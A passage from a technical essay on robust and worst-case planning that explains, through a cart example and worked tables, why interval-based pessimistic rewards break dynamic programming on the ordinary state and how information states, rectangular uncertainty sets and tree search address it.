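The planner could instead store the value for the widest interval that any plan can produce at 1 m, 0.8 m to 1.2 m. From that interval, a wheel move is worth 0 and a geared move 0.8, so it would store 0.8. This is safe, and in the original problem it even leads to one of the best plans, using the wheel and then the gears. But it undervalues starting with the gears, because a wheel move is safe after that. If using the wheel for the first move carried a penalty of 0.3, the planner would value starting with the wheel at 0.5 and starting with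 the gears at 0.6, so it would use the gears twice. That plan guarantees 0.6, while using the gears and then the wheel would guarantee 0.8.

Neither number works because the best second move is the wheel if the first was gears, and gears if the first was the wheel. Dynamic programming relies on optimal substructure: the rest of a best plan must also be the best way to continue from the state it has reached, whatever came before. A table indexed by predicted position stores only one best move at 1 m. It doesn't record the width of the interval, which the planner would need to choose between the wheel and gears.

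The same difficulty arises when a robot's position is uncertain, even if the robot plans for averages instead of worst cases. One common method represents the position by a normal distribution and searches a roadmap, a network of places joined by edges. In *Optimal Sampling-based Motion Planning in Gaussian Belief Space for Minimum Sensing Navigation*, Zinage, Pedram and Tanaka (2023) review such methods and note that the costs of different edges depend on one another, which violates optimal substructure. For example, a robot may reach a junction by a short route with few landmarks or a longer one with many. If the next edge passes through a narrow doorway, it is riskier after the short route, because the robot's position is less certain.

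One remedy is to remove the leftover uncertainty before it affects the next edge. *FIRM*, by Agha-mohammadi, Chakravorty and Amato, builds a roadmap with feedback controllers that bring the uncertainty to a set level at each junction. The cost of an edge then no longer depends on the edges before it, so optimal substructure holds again.

### The planned past and the real past

In the planner of Leurent and colleagues, a measurement removes the remaining uncertainty about the state, so each round of planning starts again from zero width at the observed state. The "past trajectory" is therefore the part of an imagined trajectory between the last measurement and the step that the planner is scoring. In the thesis's driving problem, it covers at most about a dozen seconds of driving that hasn't happened yet.

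The planner will also measure the state at each step of the plan, but it does not shrink the predicted intervals to account for these future measurements. This is because it is scoring a fixed plan, which has to work for every state the system might have reached by each step.

Actual events before the last measurement affect the pessimistic reward only through the uncertainty set. The planner updates this set before each round of planning, then uses it unchanged at every step of every plan. If two cars are in the same measured state and their planners have the same uncertainty set, the same plan has the same pessimistic rewards for both, even if one car reached that state by braking and the other by speeding up.

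With the cart, one measurement can change both the interval and the uncertainty set. Suppose the cart actually makes a wheel move and the planner then measures its position as exactly 0.9 m. The interval shrinks to that point, and since the cart started at 0 m, the planner also learns that θ = 0.9. The planner can then safely make another wheel move, which will take the cart to 1.8 m and earn a return of 1. If the measurement had been 0.82 m, another wheel move would have ended at 1.64 m, outside the rewarded zone, so the planner would have used the gears for a return of 0.8. In the 2020 algorithm, each noisy measurement usually narrows the range of θ instead of fixing its value.

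After a real geared move, by contrast, the planner measures the 1 m it expected and learns nothing about θ. It then uses the wheel and earns 0.8. Starting with either gears or the wheel therefore guarantees 0.8 in advance, but only starting with the wheel can lead to a return of 1 once the planner measures and replans. The pessimistic values do not reflect this advantage because they are computed with the uncertainty set fixed for the whole plan.

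### Uncertain rewards at a known state

Taking a minimum does not by itself make a reward depend on the past. Suppose both kinds of move take the cart exactly 1 m, but the penalty for using the gears is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest reward for a geared move is then −0.3, wherever the cart is and however it got there. The planner can use 0.3 instead of 0.2 and run the Bellman recursion as before. This works because an unknown penalty affects only the return from the moves that incur it, while an unknown distance changes where the cart is on every later move.

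In some problems, the planner needs no memory even though the unknown rewards are linked and so cannot be minimised one at a time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the planner knows the transition probabilities, but knows only that the reward function belongs to some closed and bounded set. He proves that a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the best possible worst-case value.

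The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights measure how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. For any policy with memory, some memoryless policy produces the same weights, and so the same expected return under every reward function. This argument fails when the transition probabilities are unknown, because the weights depend on them. Even with known probabilities, the result does not guarantee that the Bellman recursion will find the best policy, because that policy can depend on where the system starts when rewards in different states are linked.

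The policy may also have to choose at random. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a single state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the planner doesn't know which is which. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing, while choosing at random with equal probability guarantees an expected return of 1/(2(1 − γ)), or 5 with γ = 0.9.

The theorem assumes that the policy cannot observe the rewards it collects. If it could, it would choose its first action at random, then repeat it if the reward was 1 and switch if it was 0, for an expected return of 9.5. Memory is useful in that case because past rewards reveal which reward function is true.

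## Can dynamic programming work on a larger state?

Leurent and colleagues gave two reasons for not using dynamic programming: the state space is continuous, and the pessimistic rewards are not Markovian. The cart example shows that the second reason holds for a table indexed by predicted position. But whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. The office robot's ten-minute rule for mail became Markovian once the state recorded how long the mail had waited. For the pessimistic reward, the missing information is the state interval, which the planner can also add to the state.

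### A recursion over intervals

The predictor computes the next bounds ℓ and h using only their current values, the planned control and quantities that the planner fixes in advance, such as the uncertainty set. The planner can therefore compute the next interval, F(I, a), from the current interval I and the action a. The pessimistic reward p(I), the lowest reward in I, also depends only on the interval, so it is Markovian when the state is the pair of bounds.

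Let W(k, I) be the highest pessimistic value obtainable from interval I with k moves left, and let W(0, I) be 0. The Bellman recursion over intervals is

W(k, I) = maxₐ γ[ p(F(I, a)) + W(k − 1, F(I, a)) ]

Each action leads to exactly one interval, so this recursion doesn't need the ordinary recursion's average over possible next states. If plans have no end, the planner can repeat the recursion until the values settle, because each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

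For the cart, the planner subtracts a penalty for each geared move and sets W(0, I) to the lowest final reward in the interval I. A geared move shifts both ends of I by 1 m. A wheel move shifts the lower end by 0.8 m and the upper end by 1.2 m.

| Moves left | Interval | Geared move | Wheel move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.8 |
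| 2 | exactly 0 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

The predicted position of 1 m now has two rows with different values and different best moves. The value at the start is 0.8, equal to the value of the best of the four plans. The recursion also handles the variant in which using the wheel first carries a penalty of 0.3. Starting with the wheel is then worth 0.5 and starting with the gears is worth 0.8, so the planner finds gears then wheel, the plan it missed when it used the table of predicted positions.

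Dynamic programming still saves work in this problem. In a ten-move version, the interval depends only on how many moves the cart has made and how many of them used the wheel, so the planner has to compare the two actions at 55 intervals. That is more than the ten positions it needs when it knows that θ = 1, but far fewer than the 1,024 plans.

### Information states

In control theory, an information state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for planning. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) gives a general definition for worst-case problems. From the summary and the next action, the planner must be able to compute the same worst cost for the step, and the same set of possible next values of the summary, as it could from its full memory of observations and actions. The paper proves, by working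 backwards from the last step, that dynamic programming over such a summary gives the same values as dynamic programming over the full memory.

The state interval meets both conditions for pessimistic rewards. The predicted position fails the first condition, as the cart example showed.

An information state does not have to be compact. In one of the paper's examples, measurements arrive several steps late, and the last measured state and the actions since then form an information state. A planner scoring a fixed plan is in a similar position because it uses no new measurements until the plan ends. It could use the last measured state and the planned actions as its summary, but then each plan would have its own row in the table, and dynamic programming would save no work. The interval is a better summary only to the extent that different plans lead to the same interval.

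When the planner cannot measure the state exactly, a standard information state is the set of all states consistent with the planner's memory. For a fixed plan with no measurements along the way, this set is the reachable set, and the state interval is a box that contains it.

Planning with sets of states is much older than the pessimistic reward. Witsenhausen's 1966 MIT report, *Minimax controls for uncertain systems*, is an early work on worst-case control. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), Bertsekas and Rhodes modelled the problem as a game between a controller and an adversary called Nature, who take turns. They started with a set of acceptable final states and worked backwards to find the states from which the controller can reach that set whatever Nature does. In the cart example, the rewarded zone from 1.7 m to 2.3 m becomes a zone from 0.7 m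 to 1.3 m one move earlier, because the gears can move the cart into the rewarded zone from anywhere in the earlier one.

That calculation assumes the controller can measure the state before each move. For noisy measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes used the set of states consistent with the measurements so far, which the controller can update after each new one. They found that exact sets are very hard to compute unless they have flat sides, so they approximated them with ellipsoids.

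The same two researchers stated the principle more generally in *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973). A sufficiently informative function is the worst-case counterpart of a sufficient statistic, a summary of data that keeps everything relevant. They suggested dynamic programming as a general method but found only a limited class of problems in which separating estimation from the choice of action makes the controller easier to compute.

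Later work extended the idea to other settings. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, used an information state for nonlinear systems with persistent bounded noise. *Worst-case Guarantees for Remote Estimation of an Uncertain Source* (2019) covers partly visible states, where the planner keeps the visible part and the set of possible values of the hidden part. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) includes a proof that repeated dynamic programming converges when the task has no end.

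The principle was therefore nearly fifty years old when Leurent and colleagues published their planner in 2020. Non-Markovian rewards rule out dynamic programming on the ordinary state, but not on a larger one. Whether that is practical depends on how much larger the state has to be.

### When one extra number is enough

Some rewards depend on the past, but the planner needs to remember very little to compute them. Suppose a refrigerated truck makes a series of deliveries, and the payment at each stop depends on the highest temperature the cargo has reached since the start. The planner only has to add that temperature to the state and update it at each step. Similarly, if a planner receives the lowest reward so far at every step, it can store that number, m, and replace it with min(m, r) when a new reward r arrives.

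If only the lowest reward of the whole trajectory counts, the state needs no extra number at all. The planner can store the best lowest reward obtainable from each state, because

min(r₀, r₁, r₂, …) = min(r₀, min(r₁, r₂, …))

The 2023 paper by Dave and colleagues uses a recursion of this form to minimise the highest cost of any single step. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) handles sums of costs by adding the cost accrued so far to the state, so the planner can evaluate the sum as a single cost at the last step.

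A minimum over past steps can be stored as one number because later events can't change past rewards. But the pessimistic reward is a minimum over the states the system might be in now, and those change at each step. To find the next minimum, the planner needs to know the whole set of possible states, or at least a box that contains it. A box takes two numbers for each state variable, while a single known state takes one.

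### How large the tables become

The body with friction has four state variables. If the planner divides each into 20 cells, the ordinary state has 20⁴ = 160,000 cells. Adding the lowest reward so far as a fifth variable, also divided into 20 cells, would raise that to 3.2 million.

An interval of one variable is a run of neighbouring cells, and 20 cells contain 20 × 21/2 = 210 such runs. With four variables there are 210⁴ intervals, or about 1.9 billion, roughly 12,000 times the number of ordinary cells. At four bytes per value, the table grows from less than a megabyte to nearly eight gigabytes. A modern computer can store that, but a fifth variable would multiply it by 210. In traffic, even the ordinary table was impractical, so the continuous state space would have ruled out a grid even if the reward were not pessimistic.

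A coarse grid also makes the values more pessimistic. To keep the true state inside the interval, the planner must round each lower bound down to the edge of a cell and each upper bound up. Unless the system's dynamics shrink old errors, rounding can widen the interval by as much as one cell at each end at every step. Over a dozen steps, that alone could stretch an interval across all 20 cells.

Using boxes still takes much less computation than using exact sets. A system with 20 possible states has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets of states. For the 160,000 cells of the friction problem, the number of sets has more than 48,000 digits.

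The 2023 paper by Dave and colleagues shows how a planner can use an approximate information state instead, and it bounds how much worse the result can be. The bound assumes that reward changes gradually with the system's inputs, which is false when the state is continuous and a collision suddenly removes all reward.

The planner doesn't have to fill in the whole table, because it only needs the intervals it can reach from the current state. This helps most when many plans lead to the same intervals, as with the cart. In a system with friction, changing the order or timing of the forces usually changes the interval, so there can be almost as many intervals as plans. In the driving problem, the planner chooses one of five actions twelve times, which gives about 244 million plans.

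Meriaux (2024), in *Robust shortest path with local information revelation*, a master's thesis from McGill University, found a similar growth in a problem with no continuous variables. A traveller crosses a network of junctions whose roads have uncertain costs. The traveller starts with a list of possible worlds, each of which assigns a cost to every road, and sees the true costs of the outgoing roads at each junction. The information state is the current junction together with the worlds that fit everything the traveller has seen. (It also lists the roads available there, but in the example below the junction and the worlds determine these.)

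In the thesis's smallest example, the traveller is on a 3-by-3 grid and knows that one of two doors to the destination is locked, but not which. A fixed route through either door might fail. The best policy is to walk to one door and turn back if it is locked, which takes at most ten moves. Nine junctions and three non-empty sets of worlds give 27 combinations, of which 24 can occur.

Value iteration, which repeats the Bellman recursion until the values settle, converges to the best policy, but its computation grows exponentially with the size of the network and the amount of uncertainty. The thesis's largest test has 168 possible worlds, and at most 4⁸ = 65,536 of their roughly 4 × 10⁵⁰ non-empty subsets can arise. This is because the test has eight uncertain roads, and for each one the traveller either knows which of three possible costs it has or doesn't know its cost. Each further road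 of this kind would still multiply that limit by four.

For larger networks, Meriaux uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences of moves instead of filling in a complete table. A neural network estimates the values of situations the search has not explored. The method approaches the exact answer only as the tree nears completion, so a search stopped early lacks the guarantee that value iteration provides.

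### When the unknown parameter is constant

Dynamic programming over intervals finds the plan with the highest pessimistic value, but this value can be lower than the plan's worst-case value. Suppose the cart can also reverse its wheel, which moves it back θ metres. One wheel move forward and one back return the cart to the start, whatever θ is. The interval recursion puts the cart's final position between −0.4 m and 0.4 m, because it allows θ to be 1.2 on the way out and 0.8 on the way back, or vice versa. If the cart earns a reward of 1 for ending within 0.3 m of the start, this plan has a pessimistic value of 0 and a worst-case value of 1.

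To avoid this, the planner has to store which positions go with which values of θ. After the forward move, the position always equals θ, so the possible pairs of position and θ run from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.2). Subtracting θ from the position then always gives 0. A box around the pairs would not be enough, because it would also contain impossible pairs such as (0.8, 1.2).

If θ is constant, the set of possible state-parameter pairs exactly summarizes where the system could be. To compute the worst-case value of a plan with rewards at several steps, the planner also needs the lowest return so far for each pair, because the same θ has to account for all the rewards. Dave and colleagues (2022) describe the equivalent for costs, which is the highest cost that could have accrued on the way to each possible state.

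Measurements can make the summary much smaller. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system with one state variable:

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ + wₜ

The controller starts at x = 0 and measures x exactly at each step. It knows that the disturbance w is between −1 and 1 and that the constant a is between −Δ and Δ. It aims to minimise the largest value of |x| in the worst case. Ho proves that the best achievable limit is 1 + Δ. A controller can reach it by storing only three numbers in place of the whole past: the current state and the two endpoints of the interval of values of a that fit the data. It then acts as if a were at the midpoint of that interval.

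If a could change at every step, which would make the uncertainty set rectangular, the controller would not need to remember anything about it. But no controller could then keep x bounded when Δ is 1 or more. With Δ = 2, for example, the guaranteed limit is 3 if a is constant, but there is none if a can vary, so a planner that treats a constant a as variable can lose the guarantee entirely.

Rantzer's *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives a compact summary of the past for systems with several variables. The controller stores the current state and a matrix that records how well every possible model fits the past data. It adds a term to the matrix after each step, but the matrix stays the same size. Rantzer solves the Bellman equation exactly, but only for a restricted family of systems and a quadratic cost. With four state variables, the matrix contains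 78 distinct numbers, so without the exact formula, solving the equation on a grid would be impractical. The arbitrary rewards that Leurent and colleagues wanted to allow have no such formula.

Other summaries stay compact because there are few possibilities to track. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) derives one for noisy or partial measurements when the unknown parameters have finitely many possible values. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2023) derives one when each measurement fits only a limited number of states, as with a sensor that shows how far a system is from zero but not on which side.

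All these controllers use feedback policies, so they can plan to act on what later measurements reveal, which the interval recursion cannot do.

### Discarding plans by inclusion

The planner can sometimes reject a plan without finding another that leads to exactly the same interval. Suppose interval J lies inside interval I, with the same number of moves left. The lowest reward in J is at least as high as the lowest reward in I. If the predictor preserves inclusion, any action leads from J to an interval inside the one it leads to from I, so the same comparison holds at every later step. Therefore

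W(k, J) ≥ W(k, I) whenever J lies inside I

Both predictors in the 2020 paper preserve inclusion. For the improved predictor, this follows from the Metzler condition, by nearly the same argument that keeps the true state inside the interval. If the lower bounds of the inner and outer intervals meet in one variable, the inner bound rises at least as fast, so it cannot fall below the outer one. The same holds in reverse for the upper bounds. A predictor that switched methods according to the size of the interval might not preserve inclusion.

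Suppose two plans have made the same number of moves, and one plan's interval lies inside the other's. If the plan with the smaller interval has collected at least as much pessimistic reward, the planner can discard the other plan and all its continuations. In the earlier friction example, the interval for waiting and then pushing harder lies inside the interval for the long push, so the planner can discard the long push unless it has already collected more reward.

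In the cart example, starting with the gears gives the smaller interval but lowers the reward by 0.2, so the planner must keep both options. If starting with the wheel lowered the reward by 0.3, the planner could discard it after one move.

This test is less useful with many variables, because one box must fit inside the other in every variable. Two plans that take a car to different places usually fail it, however much their uncertainty differs. It works best for plans that lead to nearly the same place with different amounts of uncertainty.

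Similar shortcuts can fail when the planner learns along the way. Meriaux's thesis removes a possible world from the list if every road costs at least as much in another world. The proof assumes that any policy's total cost is no higher in the removed world, but a policy that depends on observations may take a different route there.

The 3-by-3 grid is a counterexample if the road from the start to a dead end also has an uncertain cost. In world A, the top door is open and the dead-end road costs 2. In world B, the bottom door is open and that road costs 1. World C combines the open top door of A with the dead-end cost of B. No road in C costs more than in A, so the rule removes C. The traveller then believes the cost of the dead-end road reveals which door is open, and expects to arrive in four moves. If C is the true world, the traveller goes to the locked bottom door first and needs ten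 moves.

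## When does worst-case dynamic programming work on the ordinary state?

Leurent and colleagues' planner must track an interval because it scores fixed plans. A planner that scores feedback policies can assume it will know the exact state before each choice. If the worst case can also differ at every step, the planner can run dynamic programming on the ordinary state. Robust Markov decision processes (MDPs) make both assumptions.

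A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model behind the Bellman recursion, consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) established the conditions under which dynamic programming works, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) relaxed them.

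### The robust Bellman equation

The robust version of the recursion adds a minimum inside the maximum:

V(k, s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min over p in C(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(k − 1, s′) ]

Here C(s, a) contains the probability distributions over next states that the planner considers possible after action a in state s. The planner finds the worst distribution for each action, then picks the action whose worst case is best.

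The inner minimum is often easy to compute. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an action can leave a robot at its goal (worth 10, with probability 0.5 to 0.8), delayed (worth 5, with probability 0.1 to 0.4) or stuck (worth 0, with probability 0.05 to 0.2). The planner starts with the lower limits, which add up to 0.65, and assigns the remaining 0.35 to the worst outcomes first. It adds 0.15 to "stuck", which reaches its upper limit of 0.2, and the other 0.2 to "delayed", which reaches 0.3. The worst expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.5.

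A policy found this way needs no memory and no randomness, because it takes the best action for whatever state the planner observes.

The planner does need memory if its sensors show only part of the state. Galesloot and colleagues handle this case by alternating two steps. First, they train a neural network on one model from the set and extract a policy with a small, finite memory. Then they use robust dynamic programming to find the worst model for that policy, and they train on that model in the next round. The second step also gives an exact worst-case value for each policy, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the network learned.

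### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This matches the uncertainty set only if the set allows all the minimizing distributions at once, a property called rectangularity. A set is rectangular by state-action pair if the choice of distribution for one pair does not restrict the choice for any other. The name comes from rectangles, in which any allowed x can go with any allowed y.

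Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a stockroom example to show that rectangularity by state-action pair can be too pessimistic. Tomorrow's stock depends on today's stock, today's order and an uncertain demand. If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, the worst case can combine low demand after a large order with high demand after a small one, although customers do not know what the manager ordered. Rectangularity by state, a weaker condition, lets the worst demand depend on the current stock but requires it to be the same for every possible order.

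If a set of models is rectangular by state, it contains every hybrid that copies one of its models in some states and another in the rest. The cart's set fails this test when θ is an unknown constant, because a hybrid could have θ = 0.8 at the start of the track and θ = 1.2 a metre further on. The set in the 2020 paper also fails, because each friction coefficient has a single value at every position and speed.

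### A worst case chosen afresh at each state

Suppose a system pays 1 and then 0 under model 1, and 0 and then 1 under model 2. If one of the models is true throughout, the total is 1 either way. The robust recursion works backwards and takes the lowest possible payment at each step. The lowest second payment is 0, under model 1, and the lowest first payment is also 0, under model 2, so the recursion returns a guarantee of 0 instead of 1.

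Worst-case dynamic programming on the ordinary state calculates the largest total penalty the system can incur if an adversary can switch models between penalties. This may be appropriate for wind or customer demand, which change from one step to the next, but it is too pessimistic for a constant such as the friction of a particular surface.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much the worst-case return can depend on whether the model may change over time. A system has two states, A and B, and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Model 1 always sends it to A and model 2 always sends it to B. It starts in A, with γ = 0.9. If either model holds throughout, the return is at least 9, out of a maximum of 10. If the true model can also be a constant mixture of the two, the lowest return is about 4.99. An adversary who can switch models at every step can make the system change state every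 time, which reduces the return to 0. The robust recursion also gives 0, because it uses model 2 in state A and model 1 in state B.

The recursion never overstates the guarantee, because it in effect replaces the uncertainty set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, and adding models can only lower the worst case. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for sets that include every mixture of their models. For such a set, the recursion gives the exact worst-case value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular by state.

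The recursion can be exact without rectangularity for some rewards. Suppose every transition is a known blend of a few uncertain distributions shared by all states. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst version of each shared distribution is the one that leads to the lowest future value, which is the same version for every state. A single model is then the worst for every state, so an adversary gains nothing by switching models. This argument fails if rewards depend on the next state, because different states can then have different worst versions of the same distribution.

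Changing the objective is another way to avoid the rectangularity condition. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) distinguishes a static problem, in which one model holds throughout, from a dynamic one, in which an adversary picks a model at each step in response to what has happened. Dynamic programming works for the dynamic problem whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. When it also works for the static problem, the two problems have the same value.

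### When memory helps

If the model cannot change, a planner can learn which model is true and use that knowledge later. Another of Grand-Clément's examples works like a robot choosing between two tunnels at a junction. One tunnel gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and both lead back to the junction. The robot does not know which tunnel has the reward. The table shows the highest expected return that the robot can guarantee with γ = 0.9, under different assumptions.

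| Assumption about the tunnels | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Each tunnel may be empty, whatever the other contains | 0 |
| One tunnel has the reward, but it may be a different one on each visit | 2.37 |
| One tunnel has the reward, and it is always the same one | 4.29 |
| The robot knows which tunnel has the reward | 4.74 |

The first row follows from rectangularity by state-action pair. In the second row, the set is rectangular only by state, and the best policy is to choose a tunnel at random on every visit, because a predictable robot could find the reward missing every time. In the third row, one random choice reveals which tunnel has the reward, so the robot loses only half the reward from the first visit compared with the last row.

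The second and third rows use the same uncertainty set, which is rectangular by state, so rectangularity alone does not make memory useless. The set must also include mixtures of its models. If the first tunnel could lead to the reward with any constant probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p, then p could be one half. Every policy would then have an expected return of 2.37, and the robot would learn nothing useful from its visits. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that if a set is closed, bounded and rectangular by state, and contains all mixtures of its models, some memoryless policy achieves the best possible guarantee.

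Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of assumptions about the planner, the adversary and the uncertainty set, all with rectangular sets. The recursion gives the planner's true guarantee in 31 of them. In the other five, the planner can use information that the adversary cannot, either by remembering the past or by changing its policy over time. Wang and colleagues link these failures to the planner's ability to learn about the adversary.

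They also construct a learning policy for a planner facing a constant model, and show that it approaches the best possible performance as γ approaches 1. The tunnel example gives an idea of why this is possible. The robot loses about half a reward by learning, however long it continues, while the total it can earn grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, again with a single unknown model. In this setting too, the best policy may have to depend on the past, and the standard robust Bellman equation may not describe that policy.

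### How hard the problem is without rectangularity

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that involves no decisions. A traveller moves at random around n towns joined by one-way roads and earns 1 on each visit to the home town. The probabilities of the roads leaving each town add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of the roads entering it. The condition on entering roads links the probabilities at different towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular.

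In the worst case, the traveller stays away from home as long as possible. Under these rules the average time between visits cannot exceed n steps, and the discounted return cannot be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ). The return reaches that limit only if the roads allow a round trip that passes through every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

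Li shows that planning can be hard even when evaluating a policy is easy. Li's problem has only two possible models, so the planner can find a policy's worst-case cost by computing its cost under each. In each round t, the planner chooses between two options. One costs wₜ under model 1 and nothing under model 2, and the other does the reverse. The worst-case cost is the larger of the total costs under the two models, so the best plan divides the weights between them as evenly as possible. With weights of 3, 5 and 8, the planner can assign 3 and 5 to one model and 8 to the other, for a worst-case cost of 8. With long lists of large numbers, deciding whether an even split exists is NP-hard.

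Choosing by coin flip would make this version easy, because it halves the expected cost under both models. Li therefore adds a second choice to each round that raises the cost of coin flips, and proves that the problem is still NP-hard. He also shows that methods that improve a policy in small steps can get stuck. In a small example with two models, they can stop at a policy whose worst-case cost is 0 even though another policy's is −1.

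These results apply to policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. In the example with weights of 3, 5 and 8, a planner with memory would know the true model after the first round and incur no further cost, so its worst-case cost would be 3. But memory does not make the general problem easy. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy with memory is also NP-hard for two models, and Li points out that the description of such a policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

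According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the general robust problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even with small numbers, unlike the problem of dividing numbers evenly, which is hard only when the numbers are large. The robust problem is strongly NP-hard whether or not the set includes mixtures of its models.

The costs matter as well as the transition probabilities. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that when the transitions are rectangular by state-action pair but the uncertain costs are linked across states, even finding a policy within a small fixed margin of the best is NP-hard.

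Rectangularity helps less when the objective is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the planner's return and the best return it could have had if it had known the true model. Each model changes both the policy's return and the return it is compared with, so the worst model in one state can depend on the model in the others. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard even when the set of models is rectangular by state-action pair and each uncertain transition has only two possible destinations.

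Grand-Clément also proves that, with the shared distributions described earlier, evaluating a policy is NP-hard if rewards depend on the next state, even when all states share a single distribution. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

### Fixed plans and feedback policies on the cart

The cart has a constant θ, so its uncertainty set is not rectangular. The planner can still run the robust recursion by allowing θ to differ between the two moves, but the result is somewhat more pessimistic. The state is now the measured position. The rewarded zone is still 1.7 m to 2.3 m, and the penalty for a geared move is still 0.2.

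| Moves left | Measured position | Geared move | Wheel move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 m to just under 0.9 m | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | just over 1.1 m to 1.2 m | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 m | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

This recursion uses the lowest value among all the positions that the first move could lead to, so its guarantee of 0.8 is sound. The recursion on predicted positions left some of these out and overstated the guarantee.

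The best fixed plan also guarantees 0.8, but the two methods have different average returns. To compare these averages, suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The planners do not use this assumption.

The fixed plan uses the gears once and the wheel once, so it always returns 0.8. No other fixed plan has a higher average. Using the wheel twice succeeds only if θ is between 0.85 and 1.15, which happens 75% of the time.

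A feedback policy can start with the wheel and then measure the position. Under the rectangular assumption, it repeats the wheel move only if the cart is between 0.9 m and 1.1 m, where any θ in the range would bring it to the rewarded zone. The cart is there half the time, and the policy then returns 1. Otherwise, the policy uses the gears and returns 0.8, so its average is 0.90.

A planner that knows θ is constant can do better, because the first wheel move reveals θ and a second will take the cart to exactly 2θ. The planner can safely repeat the wheel move whenever θ is between 0.85 and 1.15, which raises the average to 0.95.

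| Planner | Repeats the wheel move if the cart is at | Guaranteed return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | never | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Feedback, θ may change between moves | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Feedback, θ is constant | 0.85 to 1.15 m | 0.8 | 0.95 |

An average of 0.95 is also the most the cart could earn if the planner knew θ from the start. The policy that achieves it needs no memory, because its second move depends only on the measured position. The rectangular recursion misses this policy by evaluating it against impossible cases. For example, from 0.86 m, the recursion allows for a second wheel move of only 0.8 m, although the first move showed that the wheel covers 0.86 m.

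The guarantee is 0.8 in all three rows because θ could be 0.8, in which case even a planner that knew θ could earn no more. In other problems, feedback raises the guarantee. In the tunnel example with a constant reward location, the robot can guarantee 4.29 by reacting to what it finds, but at most 2.37 without reacting, even if it chooses its sequence of tunnels at random.

Leurent and colleagues' planner recovers some of the benefit of feedback by replanning after every measurement. If it starts the cart with the wheel, it averages 0.90 with its original range for θ, or 0.95 if it also uses the measurement to narrow that range. But starting with the gears scores equally well under its objective, and if it does that, it averages only 0.80.

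The two feedback planners face the same tie, because they also maximise a guarantee. They reach the averages in the table only if a tie-breaking rule, such as a preference for the higher average, makes them start with the wheel. A penalty of 0.01 on the first wheel move would make all three planners start with the gears. They would then average 0.80, whereas starting with the wheel and learning θ would average 0.94.

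Despite its extra pessimism, the robust recursion guarantees at least as much as the best pessimistic value if the planner can measure the state exactly and compute the recursion without approximation. The interval predictor also allows θ to change over time, as the reversing cart example showed, so a plan's pessimistic value cannot exceed its worst-case return when θ may vary. The recursion finds the best feedback policy under the same conditions, and every fixed plan is a feedback policy that ignores its measurements.

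The pessimistic reward is thus non-Markovian because the planner scores fixed plans, not simply because it plans for the worst case. The driving problem's continuous state space still rules out a table, whichever kind of policy the planner scores.

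## How does tree search plan with a reward that depends on the past?

A table indexed by predicted state fails because two plans can reach the same predicted state with different state intervals. A search tree keeps those plans separate because each node stands for one sequence of actions from the last measured state. For example, a geared move and a wheel move take the cart to different nodes, even though the predicted position is 1 m at both. The planner stores the state interval at each node, and computing the pessimistic reward requires no other information about the past.

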